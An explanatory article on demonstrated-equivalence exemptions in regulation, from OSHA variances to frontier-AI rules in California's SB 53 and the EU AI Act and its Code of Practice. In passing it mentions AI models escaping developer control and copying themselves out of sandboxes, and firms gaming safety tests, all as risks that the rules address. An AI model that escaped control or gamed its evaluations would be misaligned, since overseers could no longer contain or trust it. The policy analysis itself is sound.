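# Demonstrated-equivalence exemptions in AI safety regulation

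## What is a demonstrated-equivalence exemption?

Section 6(d) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets an employer depart from a federal workplace-safety standard if it proves that its own methods will keep workers as safe and healthy as the standard would. The Secretary of Labor judges the proof after the workers have had notice and a chance to take part in a hearing. The order granting the request, called a "variance", sets out what the employer must do instead.

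The variance is one example of a demonstrated-equivalence exemption, which is a regulator's permission for a firm to depart from a prescriptive rule if the firm shows that its alternative meets the rule's goal at least as well. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) call provisions for such exemptions "equivalency clauses" in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of US officials and academics. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, banks, medical devices and buildings have all tried some version. The idea has become relevant to artificial intelligence since legislators began writing safety rules for the companies that train the most capable models. Rules that require no specific precautions may achieve little, but a precaution required today may be the wrong one for next year's models.

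A demonstrated-equivalence exemption is an exemption only in a narrow sense, because it frees a firm from a rule's specific instructions but requires it to follow others in their place. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which runs the variance system, tells employers that a variance is not an exemption from a standard, and it rejects applicants who ask for release without offering any other protection.

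### Three ways to write a rule

A regulator can promote safety by targeting different stages of a firm's work, which *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides into planning, acting and output.

A prescriptive rule targets the acting stage and tells the firm what to do. The older name, which *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) also gives, is "command-and-control". An OSHA standard for fixed ladders, for instance, laid down dimensions for rungs, cleats and clearances, so that an inspector needed little more than a tape measure. Among the entries in OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* is a request from a drilling contractors' association to use ladder safety devices on certain derricks in place of those dimensions. (OSHA denied it on the ground that a variance was no longer necessary.)

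A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the means to the firm. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loose performance rule requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Under either rule, the railway may mow, spray or bring in goats. The loose rule leaves room for the inspector and the railway to disagree about what counts as a hazard. Some writers on AI call this approach "principle-based" regulation, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests as a possible principle the very loose requirement that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure.

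A management-based rule requires a firm to write its own plan for managing a risk and then follow it. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture imposed such a rule on meat and poultry processors. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where it can remove or reduce them. It then sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, the department does not approve the plan in advance, but it can inspect the plan and the records and later find the plant in violation. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI law should work mostly this way, because AI tools vary so much and change so quickly that no regulator could write one set of fixed instructions for them all. They also leave room for narrow prescriptive rules, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request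 for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline.

A demonstrated-equivalence exemption combines a prescriptive default with a performance test. Most firms follow the default, and inspectors check them against it. A firm that wants to do something else must show that its alternative achieves equivalent results. This combination suits an industry whose members want different things. Participants in the 2002 workshop observed that some firms would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work it out.

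A variance is a departure from a specific instruction, so OSHA will not grant one from a performance standard, which already leaves the method open. In 2015 OSHA also refused a company's request for release from the Act's general-duty clause, which broadly requires employers to keep the workplace free of serious recognised hazards but gives no specific instruction.

### The parts of an exemption

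A workable clause has to specify the goal, the baseline rule, the applicant, the standard of proof, the decision-maker, the conditions and the expiry. The workplace variance shows one way to do this, and other regulators have made different choices.

Section 6(d), as reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, sets the goal of safe and healthful employment and measures it against the workplace that would exist if the employer obeyed the standard. The employer's methods must match the safety the rule would deliver in that workplace, which may be more or less than the rule's drafters hoped for and need not be related to the industry average. Judging this requires knowing how much safety the baseline rule provides, and often nobody does. Several participants in the 2002 workshop remarked that a prescriptive standard can act as a fig leaf, since the level of performance under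 it may be unknown and even unexamined. An applicant may therefore be asked to match a level of safety that no one has worked out.

Any affected employer, or a class of employers acting through a trade association, can apply for a variance, and the applicant carries the burden of proof. OSHA's *Variances and other relief under section 6(d)* requires the applicant to describe its methods, explain how they give equal protection, and certify that it has told its workers about the application and their right to ask for a hearing. An employer cannot get a permanent variance on the ground that it cannot afford to comply, and a successful applicant cannot transfer its variance to other employers.

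The standard of proof hides two separate choices. Let *b* stand for the risk to workers under the baseline rule and *a* for the risk under the alternative program, meaning the set of measures the firm proposes in its place. Let *m* be the equivalence margin: how much worse than the baseline an alternative may be and still count as equivalent. The regulator then grants the exemption when

P(*a* ≤ *b* + *m*) > *c*

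where P is the regulator's degree of confidence, given the evidence, and *c* is the confidence that the law requires. For the workplace variance *m* is zero, because OSHA asks for protection equal to or greater than the standard's. The Act requires proof by a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers read as more likely than not, so *c* is one half.

OSHA's officials do not calculate any of this, but the formula separates how much worse than the baseline a program may be (*m*) from how confident officials must be that it stays within that margin (*c*). Suppose the baseline rule leaves ten serious injuries a year for every 10,000 workers. With a margin of zero, a program that produces eleven fails, however good the evidence about it. A program passes if officials think it 55% likely to produce ten or fewer, even though they think it 45% likely to be worse. That may be sensible for ladders,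 but it is harder to accept where a worse program could lead to a disaster. A legislature worried about disasters could raise *c* while leaving *m* alone.

The kind of evidence behind *a* and *b* also varies considerably. A smokestack monitor measures emissions continuously, but nobody can measure the rate of an event that has hardly ever happened, so the firm and the regulator must rely on prediction for rare catastrophes. One workshop participant feared that this would invite "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own models in whatever way favors its proposal.

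Under section 6(d), the Secretary rules on an application on a public record, after a hearing and, where appropriate, an inspection, and must publish reasons. However, an applicant may ask for an interim order that lets it use its own methods until the decision comes, and OSHA may rule on that request without hearing from anyone else. The applicant can therefore depart from the standard before anyone has fully tested its proof.

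The conditions of a variance make the employer's alternative legally binding. The order must state the practices the employer will adopt wherever they differ from the standard, so a granted variance amounts to a prescriptive rule for one firm. OSHA inspects the firm against that rule, and an employer that breaks the conditions must go back to following the original standard.

The expiry matters because a finding of equivalence can become outdated. OSHA's published grant gives the variance's start and end dates, and after six months the employer, its workers or the Secretary can move to change or revoke it. A participant at the 2002 workshop gave the example of fire-suppression equipment that engineers judge safe for a building as first designed. That judgment no longer holds if the owner later changes the building's use or lets it decay. AI developers retrain and modify their systems far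 more often than owners convert buildings, so an AI exemption would need either a short term or a list of changes that end it.

### Close relatives

Several other legal devices excuse a firm from a rule or let it comply in a different way. They differ in what the firm has to show.

A safe harbor is a specified course of conduct that the law treats as compliance or as protection from liability. The firm only has to show that it followed that course, not that doing so made its product as safe as some other rule would have. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works in much the same way. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the code as a voluntary instrument, approved by the European Commission, that providers of frontier models can sign and follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under a demonstrated-equivalence exemption, the firm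 instead designs its own approach and has to show that it is as safe as the rule it replaces.

A waiver or a sandbox relaxes the rule without requiring proof of equal safety. (In a sandbox, a regulator lets firms try new products or methods under lighter rules for a limited time.) The same Act allows both, a few paragraphs above the variance clause. An employer that cannot meet a new standard in time, because it lacks the staff, the materials or the finished building work, can get a temporary order for up to a year, renewable twice. Meanwhile it must take all available steps to protect its workers and have a program for meeting the standard, but it need not show that they are as safe as the standard would make them. The Secretary can also release an employer from a standard for an approved experiment with new safety techniques. The experiment is meant to produce the safety evidence, so the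 employer does not need that evidence to get the order. OSHA calls all of these orders "variances", so the label alone does not show whether a clause requires proof of equal safety.

A risk-based exemption covers companies that the rule never needed to cover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text is in the online collection AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies above the line at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A start-up below the line does not have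 to prove that it is safe or take on substitute duties. The legislature judged that its models are unlikely to cause the harm the law targets, but warned in the law's findings that smaller companies may need regulating later.

Recognition of another government's equal rule is the easiest of these to mistake for a demonstrated-equivalence exemption, because it also uses the word "equivalent". California's SB 53 allows a state office to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. Developers can then comply with the state law by complying with the federal rule. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Officials compare the two rules once, for all firms. Developers don't propose programs of their own, and a developer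 that breaks the designated federal rule also breaks California's law.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

"Frontier developer" generally means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though the exact threshold depends on the law. These laws chiefly address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

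A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing such risks. SB 53 calls this a "frontier AI framework" and requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures its unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to use the model. The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

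The duty to have a safety framework is management-based. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own thresholds and protections, so by OSHA's reasoning an equivalence exemption from that duty would release developers from almost nothing. SB 53 also sets some fixed requirements, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. An exemption could apply to those, or to any later rule that required a particular test or security control.

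## When does such an exemption beat a fixed rule?

A demonstrated-equivalence exemption beats a fixed rule if the benefit of the good alternatives it lets through exceeds the harm from the bad ones plus the resources spent telling them apart. Most arguments for or against such exemptions are about the size of one of these quantities.

### The case for flexibility

Regulators write rules based on what is known at the time, and in frontier AI that knowledge quickly becomes outdated. *From Principles to Rules* contains an illustration of this, though it does not present it as one. As an example of a very specific rule, it describes a requirement that developers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. Later it cites 2024 research suggesting that a different method,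 which acts on a model's internal representations of harmful behavior, may be better at making models refuse harmful requests. Under the example rule, a developer that switched to the better method would have broken the law. Amending the rule could take years, since legislation is usually the slowest kind of requirement to update and standards bodies that work by consensus can be slow too. An equivalence clause would allow the new method without an amendment.

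Firms also differ in what a precaution costs them, and they know their own costs better than a regulator does. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* that mandating one technology for everybody probably raises the total cost and favors the firms that already preferred it. They discuss a court's remark that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark hardly differs from requiring headlights, and reply that the difference could matter if infrared equipment ever did the job more cheaply. Fixed rules could cause a similar problem in AI testing. Evaluators need techniques that draw out everything a model can do, and the best techniques vary between models, sometimes significantly, so a fixed protocol could suit one developer's model and miss dangerous abilities in another's.

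Developers themselves stress the incentive to invent. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, from December 2024, would have had providers of the riskiest models commit a set percentage of engineering hours to safety work. Industry commenters objected in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that this quota would lock in current ways of assessing risk and do nothing to encourage new ones, such as tools that automate red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). A developer that automated the work might even have missed the quota. The commenters wanted requirements that set outcomes, including for the security of model weights. Another industry paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft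 of EU AI code*, reported the complaint again in March 2025, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes a trade association making it about the final text.

The commenters were less keen on supplying proof. They asked the drafters to delete copyright measures that would have made providers demonstrate their compliance, because these would reverse the burden of proof. They opposed reporting every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate, which they thought would divert safety engineers into paperwork, and they opposed giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. The comments are good evidence that developers want flexibility, but they give little reason to think developers would accept the proof and outside checking that an equivalence exemption depends on.

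The case for the exemption also assumes that officials can judge a method they could not have thought of themselves. *From Principles to Rules* explicitly assumes that regulators, despite their limited expertise and information, are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding specific rules as best practice emerges. An equivalence clause belongs to that later stage because it needs an existing rule as its baseline.

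### The case against

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked whether a law's content should be settled before or after people act. A legislature can settle it beforehand, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, or announce an open-ended standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and leave officials to decide later what counted as reasonable. The speed limit takes more work to write, but the work happens once. Under the standard, every driver has to guess what the law requires, and officials have to decide case after case.

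Rules have the advantage when many firms face the same situation. If finding the right precaution costs $10 million, a regulator can do it once for 100 firms, whereas the firms would spend $1 billion doing it separately. The advantage is much smaller for the five to eight companies that California's law treats as large frontier developers, although it grows again if each of their models needs a separate proof. An equivalence clause adds the cost of judging applications to the cost of writing the rule. In return, a firm can learn whether its method is lawful before committing to it, which it cannot do under an open-ended standard.

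Montgomery and colleagues generally favor performance-based rules, but they expect equivalence clauses to produce less innovation than rules that leave the method open to everyone, because applicants must search for an alternative without knowing whether the regulator will accept it. Firms may not look for an alternative at all. US agencies proposed heavy-truck standards that manufacturers could meet either through complex modeling and road tests or by fitting pre-approved equipment. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, predicted that manufacturers would feel compelled to fit every pre-approved item.

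Opponents also fear that firms will game the test. US diesel truck engines once had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive, at the expense of emissions control, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Volkswagen later evaded the EPA's limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years.

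Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that flexible rules can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He does not reject such rules, but warns regulators against assuming that they are better. *From Principles to Rules* makes nearly the opposite point, using the Volkswagen scandal as an example of how firms game *specific* rules. The scandal gives some support to both views. The emissions limit left the engineering to Volkswagen, but the company proved compliance through a specific test, which it could anticipate, and it wrote software that made its cars behave differently during that test. An equivalence clause also has to rely on some test, so firms could game it in the same way unless the regulator also checks what happens afterwards.

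Closing the loopholes in a flexible rule can take away its flexibility. The EPA let manufacturers choose how to cut emissions, but spent decades refining detailed rules for how they had to prove the cuts. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's account of how the agency added layer upon layer of testing requirements, until manufacturers were employing teams of engineers to understand them.

The evidence on whether flexible rules work is thin. In 2017, Coglianese knew of two empirical studies. One found that New Zealand's performance-based building code led to worse results because builders faced too little accountability. The code contributed to a crisis of up to nearly 90,000 leaky and moldy buildings. The other found that letting US refiners choose how to meet gasoline rules did not reduce ozone pollution. Both studies concern rules that set an outcome for a whole industry, whereas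 an equivalence clause keeps a prescriptive rule as the default. They are therefore stronger evidence about the risks of weak checking than about whether such exemptions work.

### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

Suppose that 100 firms apply to replace a rule with programs of their own. Some of the programs are equivalent to the rule and the others are weaker, but the reviewer cannot tell directly which are which. The reviewer has to rely on evidence such as test results and engineering arguments, which sometimes makes a weak program look good or a good one look weak. Wherever the reviewer sets the passing mark, some weak programs will pass and some good ones will fail.

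In this hypothetical example, the reviewer approves 90% of equivalent programs and 20% of weaker ones. The table shows the results for two groups of applicants.

| | 60 of 100 programs equivalent | 20 of 100 programs equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, approved | 54 | 18 |
| Equivalent, refused | 6 | 2 |
| Weaker, approved | 8 | 16 |
| Weaker, refused | 32 | 64 |
| Mistakes among approvals | 8 of 62 (13%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |

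The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but nearly half the approvals in the right-hand column are mistakes because far more of the applications there are weak. Even so, an approved program in that column is 53% likely to be equivalent, which satisfies the more-likely-than-not test for US workplace variances. If only 18 of the 100 programs were equivalent, most approvals would be mistakes.

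A fixed rule also leads to errors, because it has the same effect as refusing every application. It never approves a weak program, but it rejects all the good ones, whether there are 60 or 20. A firm that is wrongly refused keeps following the rule, as it would have without the clause, and loses only the cost of applying, but a wrong approval leaves the public less safe than the rule would have.

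Let *G* be the gain from a right approval, in money saved or added safety, and *L* the harm from a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of applications that are truly equivalent, *s* the share of equivalent programs that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of weaker programs that the reviewer approves. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the exemption beats the fixed rule when

*L*/*G* < [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*s*/*f*]

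The right-hand side multiplies the quality of the applicants by the quality of the test. It is 1.5 × 4.5, or 6.75, with 60 equivalent programs and 0.25 × 4.5, or about 1.1, with 20. If a wrong approval does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then with 60 equivalent programs the exemption gains 54 units and loses 24, a net gain of 30 over the fixed rule. With 20 it gains 18 and loses 48, a net loss of 30.

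A reviewer who is guessing approves equivalent and weaker programs at the same rate, so *s*/*f* equals one and the approved programs are no better than the rest. A stricter reviewer can do better than the one in the table. Suppose a higher passing mark lets through 70% of equivalent programs and 5% of weaker ones. With 20 equivalent programs, the reviewer approves 14 of them and 4 weaker ones, and the exemption finishes 2 units ahead of the fixed rule instead of 30 behind. However, the reviewer also refuses 6 firms with equivalent programs, up from 2.

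### Who chooses to apply

Firms choose whether to apply, and there are reasons to expect many weak applications. Finding a cheaper method that is just as safe takes research, but a firm may be able to get a cheaper, less safe one just by leaving something out. The less safe method may also save more money, which makes it worth applying even when approval is unlikely.

Suppose an application costs $1 million. One firm has an equivalent program that would save it $2 million. It has a 90% chance of approval, so its expected savings are $1.8 million. Another firm has a weaker program that would save it $8 million. It has only a 20% chance of approval, but its expected savings are still $1.6 million. Both amounts exceed the cost, so both firms apply. If the application cost $1.7 million, it would screen out the firm with the weaker program, and the other would still apply.

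An application cost fails to screen out the weak program if that program saves enough. If it would save $12 million, its firm expects to gain $2.4 million from applying, before the application cost. A cost of $2 million would then deter the firm with the equivalent program but not the firm with the weak one. In this example, a higher cost helps only while the weak program saves less than 4.5 times as much as the equivalent one, and 4.5 is again *s*/*f*. A sharper test raises this ratio, so it improves the pool of applicants as well as the decisions.

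Penalties are better targeted, because they fall on firms whose programs turn out to be weak. Suppose the program that saves $12 million still costs $1 million to apply for, and the regulator fines a firm $20 million if it later finds that an approved program was weaker than the rule. If the regulator catches half of such programs, the expected fine is $10 million and the firm does better by not applying. If it catches one in ten, the expected fine is $2 million and the firm applies. The Mercatus Center, which published the paper by Montgomery and colleagues, advises agencies to consider large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely or costly. Volkswagen's cheating went undetected for seven years, which shows why the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine.

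A penalty does not deter a firm that believes its weak program is safe. Penalties are also limited because a firm that causes a massive loss may be unable to pay for it, as Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) note about banks in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. Repeated applications are another gap. If a refused firm could keep reapplying, and each independent review had about a 20% chance of approving a weak program, the program would have a 49% chance of approval within three attempts. A regulator can close that gap by requiring a refused applicant to show what it has changed.

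### Conditions for the exemption to win

In the model, a program is either equivalent or not, which makes sense only if the goal is measurable and covers everything the rule was protecting. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes a US test that required medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied with caps that many adults also struggled to open, and some of those adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, a regulator that measured only how often an AI model refuses dangerous requests could exempt a program that was worse at protecting the model's weights.

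Weak programs must fail the test far more often than good ones. Regulators can improve on a one-off test by varying its conditions so that firms cannot prepare for them, and by monitoring programs after approval. It is hard to say whether anyone can yet test the safety of a frontier model that well.

The harm from a wrong approval has to be limited, because doubling it halves the share of weak programs the reviewer can approve before the exemption does worse than the fixed rule. Suppose a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good. Even if 60 of every 100 applications are sound and the reviewer approves 90% of those, the exemption beats the fixed rule only if the reviewer approves fewer than about one in 740 weak programs. The reviewer in the table approves one in five. An exemption from a paperwork requirement could still beat the fixed rule at that error rate,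 but an exemption from a safeguard against a mass-casualty weapon could not.

A regulator can also limit the harm from a wrong approval by withdrawing it quickly, though this may be harder in practice than on paper. Kotowski and colleagues model a regulator that announces a general duty of care for banks and settles on the required level of capital after seeing what the banks do. This can work well with many small banks, whose choices reveal what compliance costs them. A single large bank can exploit it by holding too little capital, knowing that the regulator will not insist on more once the correction would cost more than it is worth. A developer that has built its training and release process around an approved alternative would be in a similar position if the regulator considered revoking the approval. An expiry date helps because the developer then has to win its exemption again, and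 the regulator does not have to take it away. Some harms cannot be reversed, however. If a weaker security program lets someone steal a model's weights, going back to the rule will not recover them.

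## Where does EU AI law let developers prove an alternative?

The EU's AI Act has one clause that closely resembles a demonstrated-equivalence exemption, but frontier developers have not yet had a reason to use it. The provisions they rely on require less rigorous proof, and one of them lets the developer judge its own proof.

Most of these provisions concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their providers, the companies that put them on the EU market, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 53 adds documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models as a whole. These duties are so broad that a developer has little need for an exemption. Technical standards, specifications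 and a code of practice contain the detail, and the question of equivalence arises when a developer departs from one of them.

### The "at least equivalent" clause

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means officials assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. If the standards bodies turn down the request, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable standard, the Commission may write a substitute, called "common specifications". The European Commission's *Article 41* gives providers that follow these specifications the same presumption.

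Article 41(5) requires providers that depart from the common specifications to "duly justify" that their technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". As with workplace variances, the equivalence margin is zero. The clause provides for no hearing, advance ruling or expiry date. It also sets no standard of proof, so officials would have to decide how confident they needed to be. The word "thereto" is ambiguous. It probably refers to the common specifications, which would then be the baseline rule. If it referred to the Act's own requirements, the clause would do little more than require providers to comply with the Act.

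Nobody has yet had to settle these points. Article 41 also covers "high-risk" AI systems, but a recent amendment postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. For general-purpose models, the Commission cannot write common specifications until it has asked for a standard, and it had not asked for one when it endorsed the code of practice in August 2025.

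The clause is also temporary, because once a harmonised standard appears, the Commission must repeal any common specifications that cover the same ground. A frontier developer that departs from the new standard then falls under Article 55(2), which requires its alternative to be "adequate" rather than "at least equivalent".

### "Alternative adequate means"

Under Article 55(2), as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, providers that rely on neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 53(4) sets the same rule for the documentation and copyright duties.

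"Adequate" here means adequate to meet the legal duty. If the code requires more than the Act does, a provider could do less than the code requires and still comply. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either, as the code itself states. Legally, the code is therefore a convenient way to show compliance, not a baseline that every alternative must match.

In practice the code comes close to being the baseline. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on general-purpose models that providers outside the code must report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and explain how those measures ensure compliance. They could do this, for example, with a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code's. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, so a provider that gave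 its testers ten would list the difference and explain why ten were enough.

A gap analysis shows where two programs differ, but not whether the difference matters. To show that ten days were enough, the provider would need evidence that its testers found as many dangerous abilities in that time as others would find in twenty. The guidelines do not specify what evidence is enough.

The Commission also warned that providers outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life, because officials will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission will focus on checking that they keep to the code, and it may treat their commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

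Like the work of applying for an exemption, this extra scrutiny may deter providers with weak programs, but it also burdens providers with good alternatives, who get less in return than a US employer with a variance. The AI Office encourages informal contact while a model is in training, but the guidelines set no procedure for approving an alternative in advance, no deadline for assessing one and no duty to publish the result. A provider may have to build its whole safety program before it learns whether the Commission accepts it.

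The Commission could also narrow this route. The Act lets it give a code "general validity" across the EU through a further legal act, but does not specify whether providers could still rely on other means afterwards.

### Alternatives inside the code

Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* can still depart from parts of it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which applies only to models with systemic risk.

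Recital (f) of the chapter comes closest to stating the general idea. It covers providers that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through more efficient alternative means. Signatories agree that such innovations advance the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. But a recital only guides how people read the commitments that follow, and this one does not specify who judges the demonstration or release anyone from a duty.

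Many of the commitments require "appropriate" measures, a term the chapter defines to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. A signatory that relies on such a method must record its justification and give it to the AI Office on request.

The security rules are the part of the code that most resembles a demonstrated-equivalence exemption. They list many objectives and pair each with a specific measure. For example, to prevent unauthorized access to stored model weights, a signatory should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. A signatory may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report, the document it sends to the AI Office about each model's risks and protections.

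The weak point is that some objectives call only for "reduction of the risk", while others call for "prevention". To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the developer's systems, the listed measure is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. An alternative half as effective as a sandbox would still reduce the risk. Establishing real equivalence would require measuring the alternative against the sandbox, but the text requires only that it achieve the objective. A signatory's measures must also meet its overall "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. Each signatory writes this goal itself, although it must include insiders and outside criminals.

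### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The chapter's most detailed comparison, in Appendix 2, is between models rather than precautions. A developer can skip some checks on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already accepted as safe. For example, a developer that has released a large model, A, might use this rule when releasing a cheaper one, B.

The developer must first establish that A is a "safe reference model". A qualifies if it went through the code's full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office received its Model Report. These conditions don't apply if A was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must have detailed knowledge of A, which is presumed if the developer built it, and no other reasonable grounds to think A's risks are unacceptable.

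Next, the developer looks for ways B could cause harm that A could not. To pass this step, it must not reasonably foresee any "materially different" risk scenario. For instance, if B could run on a laptop with no internet connection, criminals could use it where the developer could not monitor them. That might well be a materially different scenario even if B were no more capable than A.

The developer then runs both models on light-weight benchmarks, which are quick standardized tests of ability. None of B's scores may exceed A's by more than a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer applies this test separately to each kind of risk. If B scores 58 to A's 61 on tests of hacking ability but 47 to A's 41 on tests of dangerous biology, it could pass for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons.

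Low scores are not enough if the developer knows of another difference that could foreseeably make B riskier, such as weaker safeguards or access to tools that A never had. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" because measurements contain errors and its knowledge of A may be incomplete. If scores on the hacking tests were reliable only to within five points, B scoring three points below A would be poor evidence that B was no more capable. The code doesn't specify the size of this margin, or of the minor increases that a developer may disregard.

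A model can also lose its status as a safe reference, for example because an incident reveals a danger the developer missed. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for B or complete the work it skipped. B can stay on the market in the meantime, provided the developer still judges its risks acceptable.

A model that passes the test escapes several duties:

| Duty | What passing the test changes |
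|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | The developer need not have independent experts test the model for that risk |
| Outside access after release | The developer need not give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, to study that risk |
| Regular updates | The developer need not update the Model Report every six months, if the model passes for every risk identified |
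| Publication | The developer need not publish a summary of the Model Report |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations, protect the model, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its use of the test.

There is a good argument for these exemptions. Outside evaluators are scarce, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that their field is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. It makes little sense for them to spend a month on a cheaper version of a model they have already examined when they could be examining a more capable one. The test also directs their time to roughly the right models, because a new flagship that beats every earlier model on the relevant benchmarks cannot pass.

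The developer applies the test itself, and if the model passes, the people best placed to notice a mistake are no longer involved. The AI Office receives the justification around the time of release and has no duty to approve it first. Some of the conditions also depend on what the developer knows or foresees, so a developer that looked less hard for differences between the two models would find fewer of them. The chapter limits this problem by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and serious efforts to draw out a model's abilities, but how well such tests measure danger is a difficult scientific question.

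*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a more general version of this weakness. Developers partly decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as choices. The width of a safety margin is one such choice. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them.

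Another difficulty is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it, so B may benefit from a safety judgment that nobody independent has made. Small increases could also add up. If each new model could score one point higher than the last, the tenth could score nine points higher than the first. The code partly guards against this by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full risk assessment, but it doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation meets that requirement. Critics of US medical-device clearance, which also compares new products with older ones, have a similar worry.

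### What has happened so far

Most of the leading Western developers chose the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI is a public example of a company on the alternative route, though not for its safety measures. It signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the Commission expects it to show by alternative adequate means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

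Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls it the most prominent non-signatory and expects it to face heavier scrutiny if the AI Office follows the guidelines. In October 2026, Meta presented its Muse Wonder model as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, and that this would decide how it files in Europe. Even if Meta published the weights, it would still have to show adequate means of compliance if the model poses systemic risk, because the Commission's guidelines limit the open-source exemption to models that do not.

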